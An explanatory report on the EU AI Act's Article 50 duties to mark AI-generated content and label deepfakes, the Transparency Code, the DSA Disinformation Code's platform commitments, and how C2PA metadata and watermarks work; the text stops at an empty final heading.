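# The EU Disinformation Code and the AI Act's rules on marking AI-generated content and labelling deepfakes

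## What does the AI Act require for AI-generated content and deepfakes?

The European Union has three instruments that deal with AI-generated content and deepfakes. Only Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, is binding. It sets out when companies and other organisations must disclose that content comes from AI. The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content (the Transparency Code), which the European Commission, the EU's executive, published on 10 June 2026, is a voluntary guide to complying with parts of Article 50. The Disinformation Code is a set of voluntary commitments, mainly by online platforms, that began in 2018 as the Code of Practice on Disinformation. On 1 July 2025 it became a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online intermediaries.

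### Providers mark, deployers label

Article 50 splits its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the EU market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. For example, the company that sells a video generator is a provider, and an advertising agency that makes a commercial with it is a deployer. A firm that builds a generator and also publishes deepfakes made with it has both sets of duties.

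Providers must mark AI-generated content with a signal that software can detect, such as signed metadata or a watermark. Deployers must label deepfakes with a disclosure that people can see or hear, such as an icon or a spoken notice.

Under Article 50(2), providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. Their technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable to the extent that is technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a non-binding document for companies and regulators, gives the fullest account of these terms. The Commission considers a solution effective if it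 detects the provider's own marks and lets people tell that provider's output from other content. A reliable solution is accurate in normal conditions, and a robust one is accurate after common alterations or deliberate attacks. Interoperability means that detection works across different companies' systems, whichever marking technique each uses. Feasibility depends on what available technology can do, not on the provider's resources, so a lack of engineers does not excuse a small company.

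Article 50(2) requires the provider to use a mark that can be read and to make a means of detection available to people who may come across the content.

Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose that content is AI-generated or manipulated if it is a deepfake or is text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Commission reads "public interest" broadly, to include politics, public health, consumer safety, the environment and finance, but not fiction, product descriptions or a chatbot's reply that only the user sees. The duty does not apply to text that a human has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility, and evidently artistic or satirical deepfakes need only a lighter disclosure. The provider's machine-readable mark does not satisfy the deployer's duty, because viewers cannot perceive it.

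Article 50(5) requires the information to be clear and distinguishable, and people must have it by their first interaction or exposure. The European Commission applies this to each new viewer, so a label at the start of a video is not enough if people are likely to join partway through. A notice in the terms of use is also not enough.

For machine-readable marks, however, the Commission interprets "first exposure" as the moment when a person who wants to verify content opens the detection tool. Someone who scrolls past a marked image without checking it therefore gets no information from the mark that Article 50(2) requires. Only a label would inform them, and the duty to label is narrower than the duty to mark.

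Private individuals are the largest group outside the duty to label deepfakes. The European Commission's examples of excluded use include people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. Someone who regularly earns money from the activity counts as professional, but a hobbyist whose fake video of a minister goes viral has no duty under the AI Act to label it. The provider of the tool must still mark the file. Platforms that only host or transmit other people's content are not deployers either. The Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks and labels, and leaves stricter requirements to the DSA and other law. A company that merely commissions an advertisement, without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI, is not a deployer. A deployer outside the EU is covered if it posts a deepfake on the globally accessible internet, since it can foresee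 that people in the EU will see the deepfake.

The Transparency Code does not cover two other duties in Article 50. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot or other interactive AI system, and deployers must tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation.

### What counts as a deepfake

Article 3(60) of the AI Act defines a deepfake as image, audio or video content, generated or manipulated by AI, that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and that someone would wrongly take to be authentic or truthful. The definition excludes text, so Article 50(4) covers text separately. The European Commission divides the rest of the definition into four elements, all of which must be present.

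The first is resemblance, which a recital of the Act says must be "appreciable". The Commission takes this to mean that the content must be very similar to the subject but need not be identical. The deployer must judge this case by case, by comparing the content with the subject's distinctive features.

The Commission reads the second condition, that the subject be "existing", most broadly. In ordinary language the word suggests a real original, such as a particular politician or street. The Commission considers it sufficient that the subject exists, could plausibly exist or could plausibly have existed, because invented but realistic subjects can deceive people too. A photorealistic face that belongs to nobody can therefore count, but dragons, elephants driving cars and humans flying unaided do not. There is a good policy case for this reading, but it stretches the statutory word a long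 way. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a deployer facing a fine over an invented face could argue that the Commission's reading is too broad.

Third, the subject must be a person, object, place, entity or event. This excludes very little, because "entities" covers animals and other living things, and "objects" includes buildings, artworks and consumer goods. Since consumer goods count, the definition covers a good deal of advertising.

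The last element is false appearance, which is judged objectively, so content can be a deepfake even if the deployer did not intend to deceive anyone. Photorealistic content is more likely to qualify, but context and audience also matter. For example, an AI-generated prairie behind real actors in a film is not a deepfake, because filmgoers do not expect a background landscape to be real, but a digitally de-aged actor is a deepfake. The deployer must also consider the people likely to see the content, including children and older people who may be easier to mislead, rather than an average viewer.

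An AI-generated video of someone who resembles a politician giving a speech to an audience meets all four elements of the deepfake definition. The likeness is close, the politician exists, the subject is a person at an event, and viewers could take the speech for a real one. An AI-generated image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not meet the definition. Although the tower exists, sphinxes do not, and the scene could not mislead viewers.

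In advertising, the Commission does not treat an image of a real car against an AI-generated background as a deepfake, provided that the advertisement does not mislead people about the car. It does treat an AI-generated product image as a deepfake if the image makes the product look better than it really is.

A labelled deepfake is still subject to defamation, data protection, copyright and criminal law. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, as well as systems that produce child sexual abuse material (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

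### What providers need not mark

Article 50(2) exempts AI systems to the extent that they perform an assistive function for standard editing or do not substantially alter the input or its meaning. It also exempts them where the law authorises their use to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime.

Most disputes are likely to concern the first two exceptions. The European Commission describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new, and considers a change too great to be exempt once it affects the content's meaning, style or intent. Spellchecking, noise reduction, cropping, red-eye removal and even colouring a black-and-white photograph need no mark. Providers must mark the output when a system swaps a face, changes someone's skin colour, clones a voice, or adds or removes a person in a way that changes what the picture conveys.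 The exception applies to each output separately, so the provider of a tool that can both crop pictures and swap faces must mark the face swaps but not pictures that were only cropped.

For text, the Commission exempts translations but not summaries or substantive rewrites. According to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law-firm briefing, the exemption for translations was missing from the May 2026 draft of the guidelines and was added in the final version. This distinction is somewhat surprising, since an AI translation replaces every word of the original and can introduce errors of meaning that someone reading only the translation can't detect. The Commission evidently considers whether the substance is supposed to stay the same, rather than how much of the wording comes from a machine.

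The European Commission also places several kinds of output outside Article 50(2) that the article itself does not mention:

- source code, including comments that form an integral part of it
- very short outputs such as single words, image captions and data labels
- communication between machines that no person sees
- intermediate material in, for example, film or game production (the final output still needs a mark)

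Output from industrial and business-to-business applications may also go unmarked if it is strictly technical, is meant to be seen only by a limited, pre-defined number of professionals inside the provider's and deployer's organisations, and is not intended for use outside the company, with safeguards against foreseeable misuse. Live content that nobody records or passes on, as in a video game, may go unmarked too if marking is not technically feasible and the players know that AI is generating what they see.

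The Commission derives these limits from the article's purpose of protecting people from deception and from proportionality. That is reasonable, but a company that relies on one of them has less legal certainty than one that relies on an exception in the Act. Providers and deployers of open-source systems have the same duties under Article 50 as everyone else.

### Dates, enforcers and fines

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm COBALT reports that an amendment to the AI Act, Regulation 2026/1744 (the "AI omnibus"), entered into force on 27 July 2026. The omnibus gave providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply with Article 50(2). Providers of newer systems had to comply from the start, and deployers got no extra time to begin labelling.

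Nobody has to mark or label images, audio or video that an AI system generated before 2 August 2026. For text on matters of public interest, the labelling duty depends on the date of publication, so a deployer who generated an article in July and published it in September had to label it, unless the editorial exception applied.

The status of the guidelines was less settled when the duties began. On 20 July 2026 the Commission approved only their content. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) said that formal adoption would follow once all language versions were ready, and that the guidelines would apply only from then. The page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) now describes them as adopted and offers the text in 23 languages. The page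 was last updated on 5 November 2026, but that may not be the adoption date, which the page does not give. This makes little practical difference, because the guidelines are not binding and the Act applied regardless.

Market surveillance authorities in the member states, the AI Office (part of the Commission), and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which covers the EU's own institutions, enforce Article 50. The omnibus moved more of this work to the Commission. According to the recitals in the Council of the European Union (2026) text, the AI Office alone supervises systems that run on a general-purpose AI model from the same provider or corporate group, with some exceptions, and it also supervises deployers within that group. National authorities still supervise other deployers. The Commission also gains the powers of a market surveillance authority over AI systems that are part of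 very large online platforms or search engines. So the AI Office would normally check whether a large AI developer marks the images from its own chatbot, while a national authority would check whether a newspaper or advertising agency labels the deepfakes it makes with that chatbot.

The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower, and for EU institutions it is EUR 750,000. Anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to an authority. No fines or public cases under Article 50 appear to exist as of early December 2026. This is weak evidence of how strict enforcement will be, because the duties are four months old and the deadline for existing systems passed only days ago.

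### What signing the Transparency Code changes

The AI Office organised the drafting of the Transparency Code, but independent experts led it. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) has two sections. Section 1 is for providers and covers marking and detection, while Section 2 is for deployers and covers labelling. Kalina Bontcheva chaired the working group for Section 1, and Anja Bechmann chaired the one for Section 2. The European Commission selected the participants from replies to a public call. They included AI companies, developers of marking techniques, associations of deployers, academics, civil society organisations and specialists on very large platforms.

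The Code has legal weight because the authorities have assessed it. According to *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a note by the law firm Morais Leitão, the Commission issued an opinion on 8 July 2026 that the Code adequately covers Article 50(2), (4) and (5), and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, endorsed that assessment the next day.

Signing mainly changes how a company proves that it complies. The European Commission explains that supervisors will concentrate on whether signatories have carried out the Code's measures, and may count those measures in their favour when setting a fine. A company that does not sign breaks no rule, but it has to show by other means that its measures are adequate. The Commission expects such companies to compare their measures with the Code's in a gap analysis and warns them that they may receive more requests for information.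 The Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* states that companies must sign one or both sections in full and can withdraw later.

Signing the Code gives less certain protection than the European Commission's publicity suggests. The Commission tells signatories that they "can rely on its measures to demonstrate compliance", and on its page of signatories it goes further, describing the Code as a pathway to "guarantee and demonstrate compliance". But Bontcheva and colleagues state in the Code's objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance with these obligations".

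The first and third of these statements are compatible if "demonstrate" means offering evidence that the authorities have agreed in advance to take seriously. "Guarantee" is hard to reconcile with the Code. Faegre Drinker similarly concludes that signing is not a safe harbour and that national authorities can still investigate what a signatory does. A signatory that carries out every measure therefore has strong but not conclusive evidence of compliance. Bontcheva and colleagues define the measures introduced by the word "will" as ones a signatory must meet to comply with Article 50(2) and (5), so skipping one gives the authorities an obvious place to start investigating.

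About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026. The European Commission's list of 18 November 2026 has 266 signatories, of which 103 signed Section 1 and 219 signed Section 2, so 56 signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, the image-model developer Black Forest Labs and the avatar company Synthesia all signed Section 1. Amazon, Apple, xAI, TikTok, Adobe, the image generator Midjourney and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs are not on the list.

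Section 2's signatories are mostly small firms, advertising agencies and news sites, with some larger names such as Lufthansa, Iberdrola, Bulgari and Getty Images. None of the six large AI developers in Section 1 signed it. Their absence is less important because Section 2 covers only the deepfakes and public-interest text that a company itself produces with AI. Signing it would not have committed Meta or TikTok to labelling the deepfakes that their users upload.

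## What did platforms promise in the Disinformation Code, and how does that relate to Article 50?

The platforms that signed the Disinformation Code promised to have policies against malicious deepfakes that their users upload, to take the AI Act's transparency rules into account, and to give users tools for checking where content comes from. They did not promise to label all AI-generated content.

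### How the code became part of the DSA

Companies wrote the first version of the code in 2018 as self-regulation. The European Commission published guidance on the code's shortcomings in May 2021, and 34 organisations signed a strengthened version on 16 June 2022. According to the Code of Conduct on Disinformation's *The Code*, which gives the full text, this version has 43 commitments and 128 more specific measures, on subjects from advertising revenue to researchers' access to data. Each signatory chooses the ones relevant to its services and explains why it left out the rest. The Commission said at the time that it did not endorse the 2022 code.

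On 13 February 2025, the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national DSA regulators, endorsed the Disinformation Code as a code of conduct under the DSA. The conversion took effect on 1 July 2025. The signatories left the commitments almost unchanged, but very large platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) now face an annual independent audit of their commitments. They also report on their commitments every six months. The European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026), which announced the first reports since the conversion, describes the code as a benchmark for compliance with Article 35 of the DSA, which requires very large platforms and search engines to reduce the systemic risks their services create.

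The code is still voluntary. *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*, a 2025 analysis by Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit signatory of the code, overstates the converted code's legal force by calling it "legally binding". IRIS Merlin, a legal newsletter, more accurately calls it a voluntary code and a co-regulatory instrument. The pressure to take part comes from the DSA. Democracy Reporting International explains that a platform that rejects a commitment is expected to show that its alternative works at least as well, and the Commission can hold an unexplained refusal against it.

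In February 2025 the code had 42 signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Adobe but not X. New signatories can still join, as the French association QuotaClimat did in October 2026 at the Commission's invitation. In *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA*, Torrente (2026) describes it as the first signatory that specialises in climate information.

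### Commitments 14, 15 and 20

Under Commitment 14, signatories adopt policies against "impermissible manipulative behaviours and practices" and try to agree across services on what those are. "Malicious deep fakes" is one of eight examples, alongside fake accounts, impersonation and hack-and-leak operations. The commitment does not define "malicious", and it lets each platform decide whether to remove such a deepfake, label it or show it to fewer people. Signatories also agree to report how many cases they found in each member state and how many people saw them.

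Commitment 15 is the only one specifically about AI. It applies to signatories that develop or operate AI systems and also spread AI-generated or manipulated content through their services. They "commit to take into consideration the transparency obligations" of the AI Act and its list of prohibited manipulative practices. This wording is weak, but the Code dates from June 2022, when the Act was only a proposal and there were no transparency obligations to comply with.

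Two measures put Commitment 15 into practice. Under Measure 15.1, signatories have policies against the prohibited manipulative practices where an AI system creates or alters content. Such a policy might include warnings to users and proactive detection. These warnings are the closest the code comes to a duty to label AI content, but they are only an example of what a policy might include. The prohibited practices are also much narrower than deepfakes. The AI Act bans manipulative techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Measure 15.2 concerns the platforms' own moderation algorithms, which should be trustworthy and respect users' rights.

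Commitment 20 covers tools that let users check the provenance, editing history, authenticity or accuracy of content. Signatories agree to develop technology for this (Measure 20.1) and to join or support standards bodies (Measure 20.2). Both measures give the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) as an example. Its open standard attaches signed metadata about a file's origin and edits. A platform could fulfil this commitment with a tool that users have to open themselves.

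The code contains a clear labelling duty for political advertisements but no equivalent for AI-generated content. Under Commitment 6, signatories agree to make these advertisements "clearly labelled", and under Measure 6.4 the label stays in place when users share the advertisement on the same platform.

To fill this gap, Věra Jourová, then the Commission vice-president responsible for the code, asked signatories in June 2023 to introduce technology to recognise AI-generated disinformation and label it clearly for users if their services could spread it. The signatories did not add this political request to the commitments when they converted the code in 2025.

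### How the code fits with Article 50 and the DSA

Article 50 and the Disinformation Code overlap less than their subject matter suggests, because the code is mostly about hosting and Article 50 does not apply to a platform that only hosts other people's deepfakes. Article 50 does apply to a platform that offers its own image generator or publishes its own deepfakes.

The DSA is the binding law that covers hosting. Article 35(1) requires very large platforms and search engines to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the systemic risks they have identified, and lists what those measures "may include". Point (k) lists prominent markings on generated or manipulated images, audio and video that resemble real people, places or events and falsely appear authentic, along with an easy way for users to flag such content. These markings are labels for people to see, not machine-readable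 marks. Point (k) does not mention AI, so it also covers a video doctored by hand.

Because the list is optional, Article 35(1)(k) does not strictly require platforms to label deepfakes either. A platform must address the risk, but it can argue that removing deepfakes or recommending them less is enough.

| | Disinformation Code | Article 50 of the AI Act | DSA Article 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Signatories, for the commitments they choose | All providers and deployers covered by the Act | Very large platforms and search engines |
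| What content | Malicious deepfakes (14), AI-generated or manipulated content (15), digital content generally (20) | Synthetic audio, images, video and text for marking; deepfakes and public-interest text for labelling | Under point (k), deceptively realistic images, audio and video, with or without AI |
| What they must do | Have policies, consider the AI Act's duties, offer provenance tools, report | Providers mark, deployers label | Reduce systemic risks, with prominent labels as one option |
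| What follows from a breach | A negative audit finding and a weaker case under the DSA, but no fine under the code itself | A fine of up to EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | A fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

Under the code's preamble, the law prevails where it overlaps with a commitment. The preamble names the AI Act among the laws this covers and rules out using the code to replace or interpret them. A platform with its own image generator therefore can't answer a complaint under Article 50(2) by pointing to its policies under Commitment 15, or argue that the commitment's phrase "take into consideration" shows how strictly to read the Act.

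The code can still add to the law, because a signatory may require its users to disclose AI-generated content that Article 50 does not oblige them to label. Under the preamble, signatories are expected to take account of such additional requirements. But for companies bound by Article 50, the first half of Commitment 15 has had little practical value since 2 August 2026, because they now have to comply with the transparency duties they had promised to consider.

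Google, Meta and Microsoft have signed both codes. Google signed the Transparency Code in July 2026 (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*). TikTok and Adobe have signed only the Disinformation Code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral have signed the Transparency Code but were not among the Disinformation Code's signatories in February 2025.

### Example: a fake campaign video

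Suppose a political campaign uses a commercial video generator to make realistic footage of its opponent taking a bribe, then posts it on a very large platform a week before the election.

The generator's provider must mark the file in a machine-readable way and make a means of detection available. It does not have to add a visible label.

The campaign is a deployer, and the video is a deepfake, so it must label the video clearly from each viewer's first exposure.

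The platform has no obligations under Article 50 because it only hosts the video. But under the DSA it must assess and reduce risks to elections, and labelling the video is one recognised way to do so. To make this expectation more specific, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation on the draft revised election guidelines*, which closed on 23 November 2026, proposes that platforms should label deepfakes clearly, keep the label when users share them and quickly take down illegal deepfakes of candidates. These would be recommendations under Article 35 of the DSA rather than new law, but a platform that ignored them would need a good explanation of what it did instead.

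If the platform subscribes to Commitment 14, it has also promised to implement a policy on malicious deepfakes. How it treats the video depends on that policy. TikTok's *Report March 2026* (2026) describes a ban on misleading AI-generated content that falsely shows a public figure engaging in criminal behaviour. TikTok should therefore remove the bribery video even if the campaign labelled it properly.

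If the campaign doesn't label an AI-generated video, YouTube might still label it based on the provider's mark. According to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos*, YouTube applies a permanent label if C2PA metadata indicates that a video is fully AI-generated. This works only if the provider used C2PA and the metadata is still in the file when the campaign uploads it.

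If the video's maker is a private individual acting non-professionally and with no connection to the campaign, the labelling duty in Article 50(4) does not apply, because the maker is not a deployer. The provider must still mark the file. The platform's DSA duties and code commitments also stay the same, since they do not depend on who uploaded the video.

As a result, nobody has an unconditional legal duty to tell viewers that the video is fake. Whether they see a label depends on how the platform chooses to reduce the risk and on its terms of use. TikTok, for example, requires all users, including those the AI Act exempts, to disclose realistic AI-generated scenes. But someone who breaks that rule risks only TikTok's own sanctions, not a fine under Article 50.

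### How firm the promises proved

The large platforms cut their commitments just before auditors could begin to check them. Democracy Reporting International's *Analysis of CoP Commitments* added up the measures that eleven Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok services had subscribed to. The total fell by 31%, from 855 in 2022 to 586 in January 2025. Measures on fact-checking fell most, by 64%. Those on empowering users, which include Commitment 20, fell by 33%, and those on the integrity of services, which include Commitments 14 and 15, fell by 11%.

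The 11% drop, from 47 measures to 42, seems to be almost entirely due to Bing. YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn each kept all seven integrity measures, and Google Search kept the six it had. Democracy Reporting International found that Microsoft had withdrawn Bing from nearly all of these measures, including the commitments on malicious deepfakes and AI-generated content. So the main social networks are still committed to having deepfake policies, but Microsoft, one of the companies with the most generative AI products, dropped that commitment for Bing.

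Support for Commitment 20 was weaker. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, withdrew from it entirely. LinkedIn said the measure would require it to "develop" provenance technology, when it would rather incorporate tools from organisations better placed to build them, such as C2PA's Content Credentials. Democracy Reporting International replies that the text does not support this reading and that the code cites C2PA as an appropriate solution.

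LinkedIn's objection is stronger than this reply suggests. Measure 20.1 says signatories "will develop technology solutions", and a company facing an audit has reason to read "will develop" literally. The preamble also lets smaller signatories adapt measures to suit their services, but very large platforms can't. But this doesn't explain why LinkedIn left the whole commitment, since Measure 20.2 only involves joining or supporting bodies such as C2PA, which LinkedIn's parent company, Microsoft, co-founded.

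More broadly, the platforms argued that they were narrowing their subscriptions because many measures were irrelevant, disproportionate or too vague to audit. LinkedIn complained that terms such as "safe design practices" were open to interpretation, and Google argued that it already had other effective measures against disinformation. TikTok and Google's advertising service dropped every political advertising measure, saying they do not accept political advertisements.

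Some of these withdrawals are reasonable. TikTok and Google's advertising service account for 48 of the 269 lost measures through their withdrawals on political advertising, and a company that doesn't sell political ads has little to label. Democracy Reporting International would still like reports on how well the bans on these ads work. The number of measures platforms subscribe to also doesn't measure what they do. The argument that a platform poses little risk is weaker. LinkedIn cited its low risk profile when it left the fact-checking measures, but its own 2024 risk assessment rated election misinformation and related risks as "high".

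A platform can leave a commitment and continue the practice, but the regular reports and outside audits end, and the reports were already limited. Botan and Meyer (2025), in *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*, assessed the reports for January to June 2024 for the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded research network. Two reviewers per service checked the platforms' accounts against outside sources where they could. The study found partial and uneven compliance, and no platform offered full transparency or independent verification of its results. All four companies used labels, panels or warnings to help users identify disinformation but gave little evidence of how these affected behaviour. The study covered eight commitments on media literacy, fact-checking and research. It did not cover Commitments 14, 15 or 20, so it is only indirect evidence about deepfakes.

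The March 2026 reports address deepfakes. But they cover July to December 2025, before Article 50 applied, so they can't show how platforms responded to the new duties.

Google's *Report March 2026* (2026) for its search engine lists no new measures under Commitment 15 and none planned for the next six months. It repeats the previous report's description of a policy that bans media manipulated to deceive people about events that did not take place. Google's enforcement figure of 30,609 actions is global and combines manipulated media with medical and other misleading content, so it can't be used to measure enforcement against deepfakes in the EU. The report also describes "About This Image", a provenance tool that can tell users that an image may come from Google's own AI tools, but lists it under media literacy.

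TikTok reports more. Its entry for Commitment 15 describes the user disclosure rule, a switch for creators to label their own videos, and automatic labels for content made with its AI effects or uploaded with C2PA metadata. Creators can't remove the automatic labels. The report has no entry for Commitment 20, even though that commitment covers practices like reading C2PA metadata. In its own report, Adobe, which co-founded C2PA, urges all relevant signatories to sign up to the provenance commitments.

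In those six months, TikTok counted 22.3 million videos in the EU with the tag "AI-generated", or 32.5 million including those that creators labelled themselves. If the smaller figure covers only automatic labels, as the wording of the tag suggests, TikTok applied about two thirds of the labels and creators applied the rest. TikTok also removed about 171,000 videos posted in the EU for violating its policy on edited and AI-generated media.

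Under the code, platforms should report prevalence as a percentage of all content where they can estimate it, but TikTok gives only a count for AI-generated videos. It doesn't estimate how many had no label, so the 32.5 million labelled videos could be most of the AI-generated content on the platform or a small part of it.

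## How must AI output be marked, and where does C2PA fit?

TikTok and YouTube rely largely on marks that the generator left in the file to automatically label content from outside tools. Section 1 of the Transparency Code sets out how providers should make those marks and let people check them.

### Two layers of marking

Bontcheva and colleagues hold that for most content no single technique currently meets all four requirements of Article 50(2) (effectiveness, interoperability, robustness and reliability). Signatories must therefore apply both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Metadata is stored alongside the content in the file. It can hold detailed information that any compatible software can read, but it is easy to lose. A watermark is part of the pixels, the sound or the choice of words, so it is more likely to survive copying, but it holds much less information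 and usually only its maker's detector can find it.

The metadata must record whether AI generated or manipulated the content, and the provider must sign and time-stamp it so that tampering shows. The layers a signatory needs depend on the type of content:

| Content | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | Yes | Yes |
| Text in a file such as a PDF or Word document | Yes | Yes, from 200 tokens |
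| Free-form text of 200 tokens or more | No | Yes |
| Free-form text under 200 tokens | No | No |
| Output that cannot leave a physical product | One layer is enough | One layer is enough |

Free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply, has no file around it to hold metadata. A token is a word or part of a word, and 200 tokens are roughly 150 words. Many social media posts and product reviews are shorter than this threshold, so a signatory's chatbot can write one without marking it. Article 50(2) has no length threshold and limits the marking duty only to what is technically feasible.

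The exception for physical products covers only those that generate mainly instructive content in a closed environment and have technical measures to stop anyone exporting that content. A machine that shows generated operating instructions only on its own screen might qualify.

A signatory may also use another technique, even on its own, if it can prove to the authorities that the technique performs at least as well as the two layers. Until recognised benchmarks exist, the signatory can rely on documented internal tests, which the authorities may review.

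Fingerprinting and logging are optional additions, and neither is sufficient alone. A fingerprint is a compact code that software computes from the content and compares with a database. A log is a verbatim record, usually of text. Signatories that use either method may record only the system's output, and must let users control what the signatories keep and for how long.

Signatories must also make best efforts to preserve existing marks. If someone uploads a picture for editing and it contains AI metadata, the system should keep that metadata where technically feasible. Signatories must prohibit users from intentionally removing metadata, and must not offer or advertise tools for circumventing marks. But the Code only encourages signatories that run platforms or search engines to preserve metadata on those services.

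### How C2PA works

C2PA's basic unit is the manifest, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes as a set of signed assertions about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. The process has four steps:

1. The software that creates or edits the file writes the assertions, for example that a generative model made the image.
2. It computes a hash of the content, a short string that changes if the content changes, and records it in the manifest. This ties the manifest to that particular file.
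3. It signs the manifest with a private key. A certificate links the signature to an organisation.
4. A checker later recomputes the hash, verifies the signature and looks up the certificate on a list of trusted issuers.

If every check succeeds, the reader knows who made these statements about the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the statements are true. For example, a camera can sign an authentic photograph of a staged scene. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) treats credentials as evidence of how a file was made, and notes that the event shown and the caption still need independent corroboration.

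A missing credential proves nothing either way. Plenty of genuine photographs never had one, and an AI-generated picture may have lost its own.

Software can recover a lost C2PA manifest by using a "soft binding" to look up the original in an online repository. Soft bindings are watermarks or fingerprints that still identify the content after the file has changed, unlike the exact hash, or "hard binding" (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026, *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*). In September 2026, C2PA's list of soft-binding techniques had 44 watermarks and 9 fingerprints. Recovery works only if the creator added or registered a soft binding and someone still stores the manifest.

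### Does the Transparency Code require C2PA?

The Code does not name C2PA, but IPTC, a standards body for the news media, argues that C2PA is the only technology that fits the measure on signed metadata.

This is convincing as a description of what is available today. Signatories must adopt "relevant established standards or best practices" for metadata so that detection is open to others. The older EXIF, XMP and IPTC formats can record that AI made an image, but people can easily manipulate or remove such metadata, as Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) point out in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*. These formats therefore do not meet the requirement without a signature. A company could invent its own signed format, but it could hardly call that an established standard. Bontcheva and colleagues also write that interoperability standards are still missing "except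 for digitally signed metadata", which very likely means C2PA.

Even on IPTC's reading, C2PA is not a legal requirement, because the measure lists properties that the metadata must have, and a rival standard with the same properties would also qualify. IPTC also interprets the Code's encouragement of richer metadata as support for a particular extension used with C2PA. This inference is weaker, because the text mentions only "relevant standards".

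C2PA does more than the law requires. It can record which camera took a photograph and how someone edited it, while Article 50 covers only AI output. Leica released the first consumer camera with C2PA in October 2023. The Code encourages providers to record the name of the AI system, the company, the time and the type of edit, but does not require them to.

C2PA metadata alone is also not enough to comply with the Code, which calls for a watermark on images as well. Screenshots, re-encoding and most upload processes strip the metadata, and it cannot mark free-form text.

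### One image, from generation to detection

OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a system that uses both metadata and a watermark. Since May 2026, the company has combined C2PA metadata on its images with SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. It added SynthID to audio in July and extended its provenance work to text in the EU in October.

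If someone asks ChatGPT for a realistic picture of a flooded street, the system has to add the watermark before it writes and signs the manifest, because an image whose pixels changed afterwards would no longer match the hash. Anyone who puts the original file into a C2PA checker can see that OpenAI signed it and that AI generated the picture.

A second person takes a screenshot and posts it. The screenshot is a new file with no manifest, but its pixels are almost the same, so the watermark has a good chance of surviving.

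A journalist then uploads the screenshot to OpenAI's public checker, which finds the watermark but no C2PA metadata. The journalist now knows that the picture came from OpenAI's tools, but can't see the details recorded in the manifest. If cropping and compression had destroyed the watermark too, the checker would have found nothing, and OpenAI says it draws no firm conclusion in that case.

The journalist also had to guess which company's checker to use. At launch, OpenAI's tool covered only OpenAI's content, so it could have returned the same empty result for a picture from another company's generator as for a real photograph.

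### Who can check, and the February 2027 deadline

Signatories must provide a detector for every type of mark they use. They can publish a specification, release software or run an online service. Detection must be free, although a company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use if its detector is expensive to run. Authorities, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups always get free, unlimited access. The result should show which mark the detector found, and users must be able to download it as a signed record.

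The rules are looser for free-form text. Signatories may restrict a text-watermark detector to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, media and researchers, because weak signals could mislead people. An ordinary reader may therefore have no way to check whether a chatbot wrote an article. The restriction is supposed to end once more reliable methods become the state of the art.

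By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together through at least one of these routes:

- a common industry access method that sends each query to the right detector
- a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use
- a shared detector run by a group of signatories and open to any other signatory
- another solution that achieves comparable interoperability

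A signpost could avoid many unnecessary queries, but it may itself be a watermark, and would then have to survive the same screenshots and compression as the main one. The common access method needs no extra mark but may have to query many detectors.

SynthID's spread could make this easier. Massin lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as Google's partners. But if most of the industry uses one company's watermark, a flaw in it would affect every company using it. The deadline also binds only signatories, so it doesn't cover images from companies that have not signed, such as Midjourney.

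### How many generators mark their output

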